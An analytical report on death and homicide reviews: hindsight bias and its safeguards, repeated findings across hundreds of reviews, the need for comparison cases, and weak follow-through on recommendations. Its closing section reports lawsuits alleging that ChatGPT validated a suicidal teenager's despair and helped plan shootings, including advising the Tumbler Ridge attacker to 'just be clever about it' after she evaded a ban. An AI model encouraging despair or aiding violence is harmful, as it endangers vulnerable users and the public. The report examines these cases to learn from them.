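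Fischhoff argues that as soon as people hear the outcome of a case, they fit it into everything else they know about the case. Some facts then seem more important and others less so, and people cannot easily recover their earlier view. They may also reason backwards from the outcome and so miss the points where events could have gone another way, much as someone solving a maze backwards misses its wrong turnings. Because this feels like understanding the case, people do not notice anything to correct.

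Knowing how a case ended can change which details people treat as important. In the British study *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked groups of doctors to discuss a psychiatric case based on a real homicide investigation. Halfway through, the researchers told each group that the case had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident at all. Doctors who heard about a homicide began to stress passages about danger to others they had earlier passed over. The results are preliminary and come from only ten participants.

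A good explanation of why a killing happened is poor evidence that anyone could have forecast it. In *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, Duggan and Sarkar (2026) call explaining an event afterwards "back-casting" and predicting it "forecasting". A panel needs procedures that stop its members from confusing the two, because good intentions will not prevent the confusion.

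### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have directly tested two safeguards: hiding the outcome and arguing for other outcomes. The other safeguards are mostly recommendations, although some of the experiments suggest how well these would work.

Most panels can begin by establishing what each person knew at each time, using dated documents rather than memories, since people in the Nixon study misremembered even their own predictions. But dated records alone do not remove the bias. In the experiments by Fischhoff, Caplan and colleagues, and Kamin and Rachlinski, everyone who judged a case had the same facts about the period before the outcome, yet those who knew the outcome judged differently.

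The record can also bias the panel if someone who knows the outcome decides what goes into it. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". A fair timeline therefore includes the irrelevant signals too. If a duty officer received 40 reports on the day she overlooked the important one, the panel should see all 40. Likewise, if an employee at a chatbot company had to read hundreds of flagged conversations in a shift, the panel should see all of them.

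Another option is to release the record in order and have each reviewer write down a judgment before turning to the next page. Forensic scientists have a version of this called linear sequential unmasking. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because its examiners had wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, an error investigators blamed on circular reasoning.

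In a death review, the panel would read the file up to a decision, record how high the risk seemed and what it would have done, and only then learn what happened next. Hadjioannou and colleagues used a simple form of this method to study bias, but did not test whether it made the final judgments fairer. The method's surest benefit is that panel members cannot later change their written answers unnoticed. Its main weakness is that they usually know from the start that someone died, so they cannot really read the early pages neutrally.

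Hiding the outcome from some reviewers avoids that problem and has the best evidence behind it. In the Dutch study's abdominal pain case, ratings from doctors who were not told the outcome differed by 40 percentage points from those of doctors who knew it was bad. PSNet recommends that independent reviewers classify diagnostic mistakes without knowing how the patient fared. Lea and colleagues want researchers to test this in real investigations.

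One small experiment found no benefit from withholding results from experts. In *Can knowledgeable experts assess costs and outcomes as if they were ignorant?*, Dulsamphan, Juntama and colleagues (2023) asked 14 specialists in Thailand to estimate how children with epilepsy would have fared without a genetic test. Some knew the test results and had to answer as if they did not, while the others did not know them. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly, but with 14 people and three cases the study could have missed even a large effect.

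Hiding the outcome works only for some of a panel's questions. Reviewers who don't know the outcome can judge how high the risk looked and whether the care was acceptable, but not whether a particular death was preventable, because they don't know how it happened. A panel could therefore give a few outside practitioners the file up to the point of the decision, and leave the question of preventability to members who know the full case. This would be hard in a notorious case like Southport, where most practitioners in the country would recognise the attacker from his history. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal to split trials, so that jurors judge negligence before they learn of the accident. They think it might be the only complete cure for hindsight bias, but see enormous practical difficulties.

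One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask reviewers how the case might have ended differently. Kamin and Rachlinski describe earlier experiments in which this reduced the bias, but did not remove it, when people had to state their reasons or list facts that supported other outcomes. They asked their own jurors only to think about alternatives, which the jurors may not have done, so having reviewers write down their reasons seems to matter.

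Asking people for too many reasons why an outcome might have been different can increase hindsight bias. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Those who had to list 12 found it hard, took this as a sign that there were few alternatives, and showed more hindsight bias. The effect disappeared if they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. A panel should probably ask each member for only a few written reasons.

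Many panels ask what a competent peer would have done. This is the right standard for judging conduct, but it does little to reduce bias when the reviewer has to imagine the peer. Fischhoff's students overestimated what other people would have foreseen almost as much as what they would have foreseen themselves. Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to judge care by "reasonable and prudent practice", and the ratings still differed by about 30 points depending on the outcome. It would be better to ask real peers who do not know the outcome. They can still be critical. In Hadjioannou and colleagues' discussions, the doctors favoured admission to hospital and firm management before they heard how the case ended. Such criticism is more convincing because hindsight cannot explain it.

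Peer reviewers who are not told the outcome may still guess that a file from a review panel ended badly. Mixing in comparison cases makes guessing harder and shows how unusual a failing was. Suppose outside reviewers read 20 files without knowing that five ended in a death. They find a serious lapse in four of those five and in 12 of the other 15, which is 80% of each group. The lapses are real and worth correcting, but they do not distinguish the deaths from the other cases.

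Comparison also helps because alarming files are common. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 98 of every 100 psychiatric inpatients in the very highest risk group will not die by suicide in the next year. It also cites studies in which reviewers who did not know which patients had died could not usefully predict suicide from case notes. Plaum and colleagues recommend that hospitals review cases whatever the outcome, but they did not test whether this makes reviewers fairer.

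A panel can report how far its members disagreed, but this does not remove a bias they share. In Fischhoff's experiments, just over 70% of the people who had read an ending rated it as more likely than the average rating from people who had not. Five panel members who all know about a death may agree closely because that knowledge has pushed them all in the same direction. It is more useful to compare reviewers who know the outcome with reviewers who do not. In the Dutch case, 84% of the reviewers who didn't know the outcome accepted the care, compared with only 44% of those who did, so readers can see how much of the criticism depends on hindsight.

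### When "hindsight" becomes an excuse

Bereaved families often hear that a failure is obvious only in hindsight. That is sometimes true, but in other cases someone saw the danger beforehand, wrote it down and was ignored.

Valdo Calocane, who had paranoid schizophrenia, killed three people in Nottingham in 2023. In July 2020, a psychiatrist had warned in a hospital note that "perhaps Valdo will end up killing someone". In *We need an inquiry, not an inquisition*, the clinical psychologist Blumenthal (2024) quotes this note and argues that such remarks are "only meaningful in hindsight" and that inquiries use them to suggest that clinicians could have foreseen the outcome.

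He is right to be cautious, because many patients' notes contain similar warnings and very few of those patients kill anyone. So the note does not show that the killings were predictable. But its author wrote it before they happened, and it was available to later clinicians for almost three years. Blumenthal also describes the patient's repeated failure to take medication and his family's attempts to raise concerns. Like the note, these were reasons to take his illness seriously. Staff can cite hindsight bias in response to the charge that they should have foreseen the deaths, but not to the charge that they should have kept treating him.

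A panel can test the defence by asking whether its own criticism depends on anything learned later. The constables who found the Southport attacker on the bus knew that he had a knife and wanted to stab someone, so criticism of their decision not to arrest him does not depend on later knowledge. Criticism of the courier firm for delivering a parcel would, because the firm could not have known what was inside.

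A deeper objection is that an outcome can be good evidence about the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have failed to consider systematically what an outcome can reveal about its earlier probability or the quality of a decision. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Their experiment shows that the committee and the jurors judged the flood risk differently, but not which group was right. Fischhoff also accepts that someone who has seen two Gurkha victories in four identical wars should raise their estimate of the chance of a Gurkha victory after seeing a third.

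Suppose, with invented figures, that a ward installs a new alarm. There is a 90% chance that the alarm is sound, in which case it fails once in 100 uses, and a 10% chance that it is faulty, in which case it fails once in five. The chance that it will fail the first time a nurse needs it is 2.9% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2). If it does fail, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10% to 69% (0.02 ÷ 0.029). The hospital should then replace the alarm rather than ignore the failure for fear of hindsight bias. But a panel should judge the nurse who relied on the alarm that night by the 2.9% risk of failure she faced.

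A panel may use everything it now knows to decide what to change, but it may criticise people only for what they did with the information they had or should have obtained. Excusing a person is no reason to leave a faulty system unchanged. Fischhoff thought it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for errors in a fallible system without also improving the system.

Unfair criticism can also do serious harm. Beezhold and colleagues cite a review of 114 British doctors who died between 2005 and 2013 while under investigation by their regulator, the General Medical Council. Twenty-eight, or about 25%, died by suicide or suspected suicide. Beezhold and colleagues compare this with about 1% of deaths in the general population, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because most people die in old age of other causes. The figures do not show that the investigations caused any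 of the deaths, but they are a strong reason to be careful about naming individuals.

Hindsight can also distort recommendations. If a flood raises the best estimate of the yearly risk from 3% to 6%, a bridge operator would still cost $100,000 a year to prevent an average of $60,000 in damage, even though hiring one looks like an obvious lesson after the flood. A panel that recommends a precaution should estimate its cost in all the years and cases in which nothing would have happened.

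## What hundreds of reviews keep finding, and what repetition proves

Hundreds of reviews describe the same failings, above all poor risk assessment and poor information sharing. Different people wrote them, under different laws and about different kinds of death. Even so, the reviews cannot by themselves establish that these failings cause deaths or that correcting them would save lives, because hardly any of them examine cases that ended well.

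### The Nottingham study of 528 cases

In May 2026 the Nottingham Inquiry's legal team published a study of killings by people who had almost all been in contact with mental health services. The team started with 516 published independent reports, most of them from the websites of NHS England and the charity Hundred Families. It also invited bereaved relatives and friends to complete a questionnaire, and 67 people responded about 44 cases. Twenty of those cases already had a public report, and the team obtained reports on 12 more from NHS England, which brought the total to 528. It left the other 12 cases out of its figures because they had no report.

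The team then reviewed each case using a fixed list of mostly yes-or-no questions, which it had based on criticisms of Valdo Calocane's care and other evidence to the inquiry. Reviewers answered "yes" if the material positively indicated a problem and "no" if there was no evidence of one. Auditors checked the coding and agreed with the reviewers more than 95% of the time.

| Issue | Share of the 528 cases |
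|---|---|
| Concerns about communication, or about sharing or gathering information | 92% |
| Inadequate care planning and coordination | 89% |
| Failures of risk assessment | 88% |
| Concerns about record-keeping | 85% |
| Concerns about communication between agencies | 83% |
| Concerns about discharge planning | 76% |
| Concerns about communication with family or carers | 65% |
| Family had raised concerns about risk beforehand | 46% |
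| Shortage of resources | 46% |
| Waiting times, delays or lack of beds | 33% |

Individual cases show what these labels can mean. In one, hospital staff recorded at least 34 incidents in which a patient was violent or threatening, but nobody analysed them before he moved to a care home, where he killed another resident. In another, relatives repeatedly told services that a man was getting worse. The relative with the legal right to request a formal assessment of him did not know she had it, because nobody had told her.

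The auditors' high rate of agreement shows that two people who read the same report usually give the same answers. Answering questions about a report is much easier than judging whether a death was preventable, which doctors reading the same notes often disagree about. The auditors' agreement doesn't show that the original investigators were right about the care.

Some of the figures may be too low, because "no" can mean either that a problem was absent or that nobody mentioned it. The 46% for families who raised concerns is probably an undercount. Investigators interviewed the patient's family in only 43% of the 162 inquiries that Deshpande and colleagues examined, and they can easily miss a warning if they never speak to the family.

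The legal team cautioned that its percentages don't come from a random sample of cases, since not every report is public. It never had more than 31 attacks from a single year, although psychiatric patients committed an average of 58 homicides a year between 2005 and 2015. The team also noted that investigators wrote the reports to improve practice and did not usually concentrate on what caused the death. A "yes" therefore means a factor was present and relevant, but "not necessarily causative".

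Some of its other results are high percentages that can mislead. Ninety-nine per cent of the attackers had been in contact with mental health services, but that contact is what normally leads to an investigation. Ninety-six per cent were not under a community treatment order, which requires a patient to accept treatment outside hospital. That figure doesn't show that the orders should be used more, because most psychiatric patients are never placed under one, and the cases go back to 1992, while the orders did not exist in England and Wales until 2008.

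### The same failings in other kinds of review

Deshpande and colleagues list five themes that critics say mental health homicide inquiries keep identifying: risk assessment, care planning, communication between professionals, communication with families, and record-keeping. All five are also common in the Nottingham study, but both studies drew on the reports NHS England has published, so the overlap is not independent confirmation.

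Analysts who studied different sets of domestic homicide reviews reached similar results. The Home Office commissioned a study of 129 reviews that went through its quality checks in the year to September 2022. The study's analyst extracted 244 lessons from a sample of 34 reviews of killings by partners or former partners and sorted them by theme. Risk accounted for 25% of the mentions, support for 19% and information for 16%. For killings by other relatives, assessment and risk came first with 16% each, followed by information with 13%. An earlier Home Office analysis of 50 reviews also found poor assessments, missing records and information that agencies did not share.

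These percentages are shares of lessons, not cases, so they are not comparable with the 92% from Nottingham. A review with ten lessons about risk counts ten times as much as a review with one.

Services in domestic abuse cases often knew about the danger. In the Home Office's 129 reviews, agencies had known 56% of the perpetrators as abusers. *An Analysis of Gendered, Intersectional Dynamics in Domestic Homicide Reviews* (Gunby, Chantler and colleagues, 2025) found that services were aware of abuse between the victim and the perpetrator in 76% of 46 reviews, and that someone had carried out a risk assessment in 70%. The assessor had rated the risk as high in only 10 of the 27 cases where the review gave the result. The researchers chose reviews with recommendations for the police and other criminal justice services, which probably raised the share of cases known to the police. Even so, a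 "failure of risk assessment" was often a completed assessment that gave little warning.

Reviews about adults with care needs cover a much wider range of harm. Six in ten involve self-neglect, and some of the people are still alive. The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews* covers 652 reviews from 2019 to 2023, 229 of them in detail. Reviewers found shortcomings in 99% of those 229. They criticised the assessment or management of risk in 82%, attention to the person's mental capacity in 58%, and a lack of "professional curiosity" in 44%.

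Reviewers also praised some aspect of risk assessment or management in 31% of the 229 reviews. Since 82% criticised it, and the two figures add up to 113%, at least 13% of the reviews must have done both. "Risk assessment" covers so many separate actions over months or years that a careful reader could probably find a good example and a bad one in most long case files.

Information sharing is a familiar problem in children's cases too. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *'Mission-led' government 'must centre' vulnerable children*, serious safeguarding incidents affected 485 children in England in the year to March 2024. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Annual Report 2023 to 2024* describes timely information sharing as an "engrained" challenge. Fulford found the same problem in the Southport case.

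These failings are almost certainly real and widespread, because so many reviewers have reported them. But reviewers may also find the same things because they look in the same places. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the methods used in homicide inquiries may be unable to produce any other conclusions. A panel that asks each agency for its files and compares them with its policies will find gaps in the files and departures from the policies. In the adult reviews, reviewers criticised management in 31% of cases and staffing or workloads in 27%, far less often than they criticised frontline risk assessment. Frontline work may have been worse, but case files also record much more about a social worker's visits than about how her employer set her caseload.

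Some factors rarely appear in the findings because reviewers seldom record them. The adult reviews did not state the person's ethnicity in 67% of cases. Gunby and colleagues found that domestic homicide reviews often did not state the roles of gender and race, even where they seemed important. If reviewers rarely ask about something, its absence from a list of common findings is very weak evidence that it is unimportant.

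### Why comparison cases are needed

Poor communication may be common everywhere. Checking this would require a comparison with patients who had similar illnesses and histories, were treated by similar services at the same time, and did not kill anyone.

With comparison cases, researchers could calculate an odds ratio. The odds of a finding are the number of cases that have it divided by the number that do not. In the Nottingham cases, the odds of a concern about communication were 92 to 8, or 11.5. If 90% of the comparison cases also had poor communication, their odds would be 90 to 10, or 9. Dividing 11.5 by 9 gives an odds ratio of about 1.3. Because homicide is so rare, this would mean that patients whose care involved poor communication were about 1.3 times as likely to kill as other patients.

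In the following table, the shares for reviewed deaths come from the Nottingham study, but the shares for comparison cases are invented.

| Finding | Reviewed deaths | Comparison cases (invented) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor communication | 92% | 95% | 0.6 |
| Poor communication | 92% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Poor communication | 92% | 50% | 11.5 |
| Family raised concerns | 46% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Family raised concerns | 46% | 5% | 16 |

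The 92% doesn't show whether poor communication is a strong warning sign, a weak one or none at all, because the corresponding figure for patients who did not kill is missing. Reviewing 5,000 deaths instead of 528 would not fix this. The 46% is less striking but might turn out to be more useful. If only 5% of comparable families had told services that they feared violence, a family's warning would distinguish the fatal cases much better than poor communication would, even if poor communication was present in only half of the comparison cases.

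The comparison figure also affects how many lives better communication could save. Suppose that 90% of patients experience poor communication and commit 92 of every 100 killings, while the other 10% commit 8. If good communication for everyone brought the whole population to the lower rate of that 10%, there would be 80 killings instead of 100, a reduction of 20%. If only half of patients experience poor communication and they still commit 92 of every 100 killings, the other half commit 8, so the same change would leave 16 killings, a reduction of 84%.

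Both estimates assume that poor communication itself raises the risk. A very ill patient who drinks heavily and has no settled home may deal with five agencies, while a patient with a milder illness deals with one. The first patient probably has a higher risk of violence, and staff also have many more chances to miscommunicate about that patient. Poor communication would then be more common among patients who killed even if it did not raise the risk. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing comparison patients with similar histories, but they cannot match patients on factors that nobody recorded.

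Researchers would also have to examine both groups equally thoroughly, ideally using reviewers who do not know which patients killed someone. Investigators spend months on a homicide and interview staff, so they are likely to find more failings than someone skimming the notes of a patient who killed no one.

Such a comparison would be expensive and need many cases. Deshpande and colleagues cite an average cost of £23,530 for an independent homicide investigation, so investigating 528 comparison cases as thoroughly would cost about £12.4 million. If the true shares were 92% and 90%, 528 cases would probably still be too few to tell them apart reliably. Researchers would do better to study narrower failings, such as not replying to a relative's warning within a week, because a failing found in nearly every file can't distinguish one group from another. AI providers may find comparisons easier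 because they hold many users' conversations in the same form, but only if they keep suitable data on users who came to no harm.

Even without comparison cases, the details of a single case can sometimes show how a failing could have led to the harm. In one of the Nottingham cases, a blood test shortly before a patient was discharged showed far too little clozapine, his antipsychotic medicine, in his blood, and nobody acted on the result. Doctors know from other research what clozapine does, so a better response would plausibly have lowered the risk. The investigators concluded only that the result may have called for a closer look at his medication. A general finding of "poor communication" seldom comes with such a clear mechanism.

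Services can have good reason to correct a failing without proof that it causes homicides. Patients are entitled to competent care, and families who report a relapse should get an answer. Better communication may also prevent suicides, relapses and much suffering that would not be recorded in a homicide review. But a health trust that says a new information system will prevent killings needs better evidence than how often reviewers criticised the old one.

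### Learning from near misses

Reviewers could also study cases in which someone seemed to be in serious danger but survived, though most do not. Preston-Shoot, Braye and colleagues report in the conclusions to the *Second national analysis of safeguarding adult reviews* that none of the 652 adult reviews was commissioned to learn from good practice or near misses. They warn that readers may become used to repeated accounts of failure, or form an unbalanced view of the services.

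Monckton-Smith, Ash and colleagues tried to fill this gap for domestic abuse in *Preventing Domestic Abuse Related Homicides and Suicides* (2022). They interviewed 30 professionals from police forces and domestic violence charities in England and Wales. Each described about four cases in which they believed professional help had prevented a homicide or suicide, around 120 cases in all.

The interviewees credited advocacy most often, and it came up in every interview. By this they meant speaking up for the victim, challenging other agencies' decisions and pressing until someone acted. In one case, a hospital wanted to discharge an injured woman to the husband who had abused her. A specialist adviser objected and obtained a mental health assessment, and the woman then spent two weeks in a home for patients. The adviser used that time to sort out the woman's immigration status and find somewhere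 safe for her and her child to live.

Death reviews may overlook this sort of work. A reviewer can see that two agencies did not share information, but may not think to ask whether anyone was prepared to argue with a colleague. The interviewees also said advocates needed managers who would support them when they challenged a decision, which suggests a more specific remedy than asking everyone to communicate better.

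Some of the professionals' accounts also describe failings that would look damning after a death. In one, a man let the battery of his electronic tag run down and went unmonitored for at least 24 hours. The court treated the flat battery as a misunderstanding about charging. If he had killed his victim that day, a panel would almost certainly have listed it as a missed opportunity. A systematic collection of such cases would show how often services make similar mistakes without a death.

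The study is only a partial remedy because it has the opposite selection problem. The professionals chose cases they regarded as successes. Their advocacy may well have failed in other cases they didn't describe, and people tend to give themselves credit when things go well. The researchers did not check the accounts against a fixed list of failings like the Nottingham team's, so their study cannot supply the missing figure for poor communication. They also acknowledged that it is "almost impossible to know" whether anyone had prevented a homicide in any of the cases.

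Near misses are easier to recognise in hospitals than in domestic abuse cases. If a woman in labour nearly dies of a complication, doctors can usually tell how close she came. The World Health Organization promotes reviews of such cases, and Monckton-Smith and colleagues cite research that found a statistically significant fall in maternal deaths where hospitals used them. They also cite evidence that recommendations from these reviews reach services faster than those from reviews of deaths. In domestic abuse, nobody can observe whether a woman who moved to a refuge would otherwise have been killed. Comparison cases for domestic homicide should therefore include all similar high-risk cases, not only those someone remembers as a rescue.

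### What happens to the recommendations

Reviewers make many recommendations. The adult reviews in the detailed sample averaged nine each. If that sample is typical, the 652 reviews produced almost 6,000 in four years. Deshpande and colleagues counted 2,562 recommendations in their 162 homicide inquiries, though three of those inquiries made none.

It is often unclear how a recommendation would correct what went wrong. *Mental health homicide inquiries in England 2010–2023* (Deshpande, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025), a study of how inquiries work, found that 77% of the inquiries used no clear methodology. In 28 inquiries, investigators criticised clinical staff without interviewing any of them. The table shows how often some of the themes appeared as causes, problems in care and recommendations.

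| Theme | Root cause or contributory factor | Problem in care or services | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment, treatment, follow-up and discharge | 37 | 55 | 27 |
| Risk assessment and management | 26 | 34 | 27 |
| Clinical governance | 1 | 5 | 104 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Changes of policy | 0 | 0 | 155 |

The mismatch arises partly because the first column lists causes, and a change of policy is a remedy. A new policy may be a sensible response to poor assessment, but only if staff assessed patients badly because the old policy was inadequate. Deshpande and colleagues found that the inquiries offered no evidence that this was the reason, or that better training would have helped. If the staff already knew what to do but each had too many patients, a new policy would not give them more time.

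The plans that health trusts drew up in response had the same weakness. NHS England's website listed plans for 84 of the inquiries, with 737 actions in total. The researchers rated these actions on a patient safety scale that ranks changes to the system above reminders to individual staff. They judged 84% weak, 11% intermediate and 5% strong. A trust can write a policy or run a training day quickly and cheaply, which may explain why it prefers them to redesigning a service.

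Recommendations also recur. Professor Louis Appleby told the Nottingham Inquiry that the national confidential inquiry into suicide and safety in mental health, which he directs, had studied past homicide investigations and found that their recommendations were vague, hard to carry out and often repeated from one report to the next. One recent recommendation was for a trust to "conduct post-discharge follow-ups in accordance with policy and national guidance". The trust already had to do this, and the recommendation does not address why its staff had not.

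The Nottingham legal team found that reports from the 1990s and early 2000s concentrated on establishing basic procedures for care planning and risk assessment. Later investigators asked for structured assessment tools and specialist teams, and those of the past decade or so have paid more attention to staffing and governance. This suggests that services adopted some earlier proposals. Investigators still often found poor risk assessment, either because the new procedures did not work well or because investigators began to judge services by a higher standard.

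Some repetition is reasonable. Staff leave and their replacements need training, so reviewers may recommend training again even where a service followed the same recommendation last time. But reviewers often do not find out whether the service followed it. Preston-Shoot and colleagues say adult reviews tend to "start again" instead of examining what has changed since earlier ones and why. They want each reviewer to consider previous reviews as standard practice, which would at least show whether anyone had tried to fix a recurring failing.

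For many reviews, nobody has been clearly responsible for checking whether their recommendations were carried out. Jones, Bracewell and colleagues (2022), in *Domestic Homicide Review Committees' Recommendations and Impacts*, noted that the law in England and Wales did not require agencies to report whether they had carried out a domestic homicide review's recommendations. They cited an international comparison that found only seven jurisdictions with a duty to respond or a system for monitoring progress. They also described an American survey in which people involved in reviews mostly thought the recommendations matched their agencies' priorities, but were less likely to say that carrying them out was a priority.

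Even finding old reports can be difficult. Preston-Shoot and colleagues had to contact all 136 safeguarding adults boards in England to learn how many reviews they had completed, because some boards remove reports from their websites, often after a year. Cooper and Preston-Shoot's *Learning from Safeguarding Adults Reviews* reported in August 2026 that a new National Adult Safeguarding Board was expected to take a greater role in overseeing the learning from reviews.

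It is harder to tell whether reviews reduce deaths, and researchers have rarely tried. Jones and colleagues searched more than 12,000 records for studies of domestic homicide reviews and found only 11 that met their criteria. They concluded that there was "as yet no evidence" that reviewing these deaths had affected how many occurred. Preston-Shoot and colleagues likewise found little evidence of what adult reviews had achieved. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel (2025) commissioned an evaluation of its own work, but the evaluation's stated aims were to measure effects on policy, practice and awareness, not deaths.

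Domestic homicides in England and Wales have fallen. According to Home Office figures, they averaged 137 a year in the three years from 2012/13 and 118 a year in the three years to 2022/23. The fall is probably too large to be chance alone, but it does not show that the reviews worked, because the government introduced them everywhere in 2011 and left no areas without them for comparison. The share of victims who were women also fell from 77% to 65%, so women's deaths fell from about 105 to 77 a year while men's rose from about 32 to 41. Anyone who credits the reviews has to explain both changes.

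A modest benefit from reviews would be very hard to detect, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are useless. With about 118 deaths a year, chance would move the total more than 11 from the average in roughly one year out of three. A reform that prevented one death in 20 would be well worth doing, but it would save about six lives a year, which is less than this random variation. A single council may have only one domestic homicide in several years, so it could never measure the effect from deaths alone.

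A council or a health trust can still check whether a recommendation changed what its staff do. If a panel asks for every relative's warning to get a reply within a week, the trust can count how many did before and after the change. To find out whether faster replies reduce harm, it would need to measure outcomes more common than homicide, such as relapses, assaults and emergency admissions. It could also choose some teams at random to make the change several months before the others, and compare them with the teams still waiting.

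## The different parts an AI system can play in a harm

An AI system has no duty to act and no professional standard to meet, so it cannot miss an opportunity to prevent a death in the way a doctor or police officer can. When a death involves an AI system, a panel has to look for the people who designed it, ran it or knew how someone was using it. Which of these people matter most depends on what the system did.

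| What the AI system did | Who could have acted | Example of a missed opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced a person | Staff who decide how it responds to distress; relatives and doctors who know about the conversations | Tests show that its replies encourage despair, and the provider releases it anyway |
| Supplied information or help | Staff who decide what it refuses | The provider knows that users can easily get round a safeguard and leaves it as it is |
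| Received warning signs | Staff who review flagged accounts; whoever sets the referral threshold | A reviewer reads a credible threat and tells nobody outside the company |
| Took a harmful action itself | Staff who gave it access to outside systems and monitored it | A company lets it submit forms on real websites without checking them |

One case can involve several of these. A panel should judge each separately, because a provider may have handled one well and another badly.

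### Influence on a person

Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that by the start of September 2026, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits in American courts against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most of the lawsuits concerned ChatGPT.

One of the best known cases is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who took his own life. His family's complaint, *RainevOpenAI Complaint*, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over a few months and thousands of chats, and that OpenAI designed it to "continually encourage and validate" whatever he expressed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100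 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

Both accounts can be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still make a user's despair seem reasonable in thousands of other replies. A panel would have to read the conversations in order and look especially at what came after each recommendation.

Raine's earlier risk factors are also weaker evidence for OpenAI than they seem. If a chatbot's influence raised users' risk of suicide by half (an invented figure), one in three of the users who died would have lived without that influence, whether their initial risk was low or high, as in the example of smoking in the home. A history of suicidal thoughts therefore doesn't show that a chatbot made no difference. But it does suggest another explanation for the long conversations, since someone who is getting worse may confide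 more in a chatbot.

Lawsuits can't show how large the influence is, because they involve only people who came to harm and leave out users whom a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to call a friend. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reported that her case would proceed alongside 18 similar ones.

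In such a case, the staff who decided how the chatbot should respond to distress were the first people who could have acted. If they had test results or complaints showing that its replies encouraged suicidal users, and had the authority to change it, they missed an opportunity. They may have missed it before the user's first conversation, so a panel that reads only the final messages could overlook it. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Raine's death, which shows that the controls were feasible but not that anyone knew beforehand that they were needed.

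Parents and doctors can act only if they know about the chatbot conversations or have good reason to ask. A doctor treating a suicidal teenager would normally ask who the teenager talks to. In 2025, accepted practice probably did not yet include asking about chatbots, so a panel might record the missing question as a modifiable factor without criticising the doctor.

### Information or practical help

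A chatbot can also help someone who has already decided to do harm. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

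That is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI ignored a warning, but a weaker one to the charge that its product helped him. A provider decides in advance what its system will refuse, and it doesn't need to know any one user's plans to do so.

The provider's staff missed an opportunity if they knew that the system gave dangerous help, or would have found out through ordinary testing, and could have blocked it. A panel must ask separately whether blocking that help would have prevented the harm, since a determined user might have found it elsewhere. The provider can still have missed an opportunity even if blocking the help probably wouldn't have prevented the harm.

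### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

Tumbler Ridge is a town of 2,700 people in northern British Columbia. The local police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), already knew the 18-year-old attacker. Officers had gone to her home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooting*. More than once they detained her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and in some cases she went to hospital. Global News reported that police had also seized guns from the home but returned them after a successful court petition.

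In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account, and a person then reviewed it. Newsday reported that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. The company concluded that it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It banned the account but did not contact the police.

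Who made that decision is in dispute. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about the public relations chief "absolutely false". He told Bond that the investigators and lawyers who handle referrals report to him, and that political factors play no part.

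After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the RCMP had released her name. CP24 reported that she somehow evaded the company's systems for stopping banned users from returning.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant, wounded 27 people, and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the attack. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting the banned account.

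The province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest on 3 March. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that a jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public. The jury will consider how the attacker got the weapons, what mental health care is available in remote areas, and what part AI played. Baidwan also wants the inquest to examine how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026).

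Much of what the public knows about her conversations came out later. *Mother Jones* published two articles that autumn based on her chat logs. One, which a Canadian news site republished as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), includes ChatGPT's advice to "Just be clever about it". On 3 December a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed in the lawsuits and allowed only narrow redactions (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

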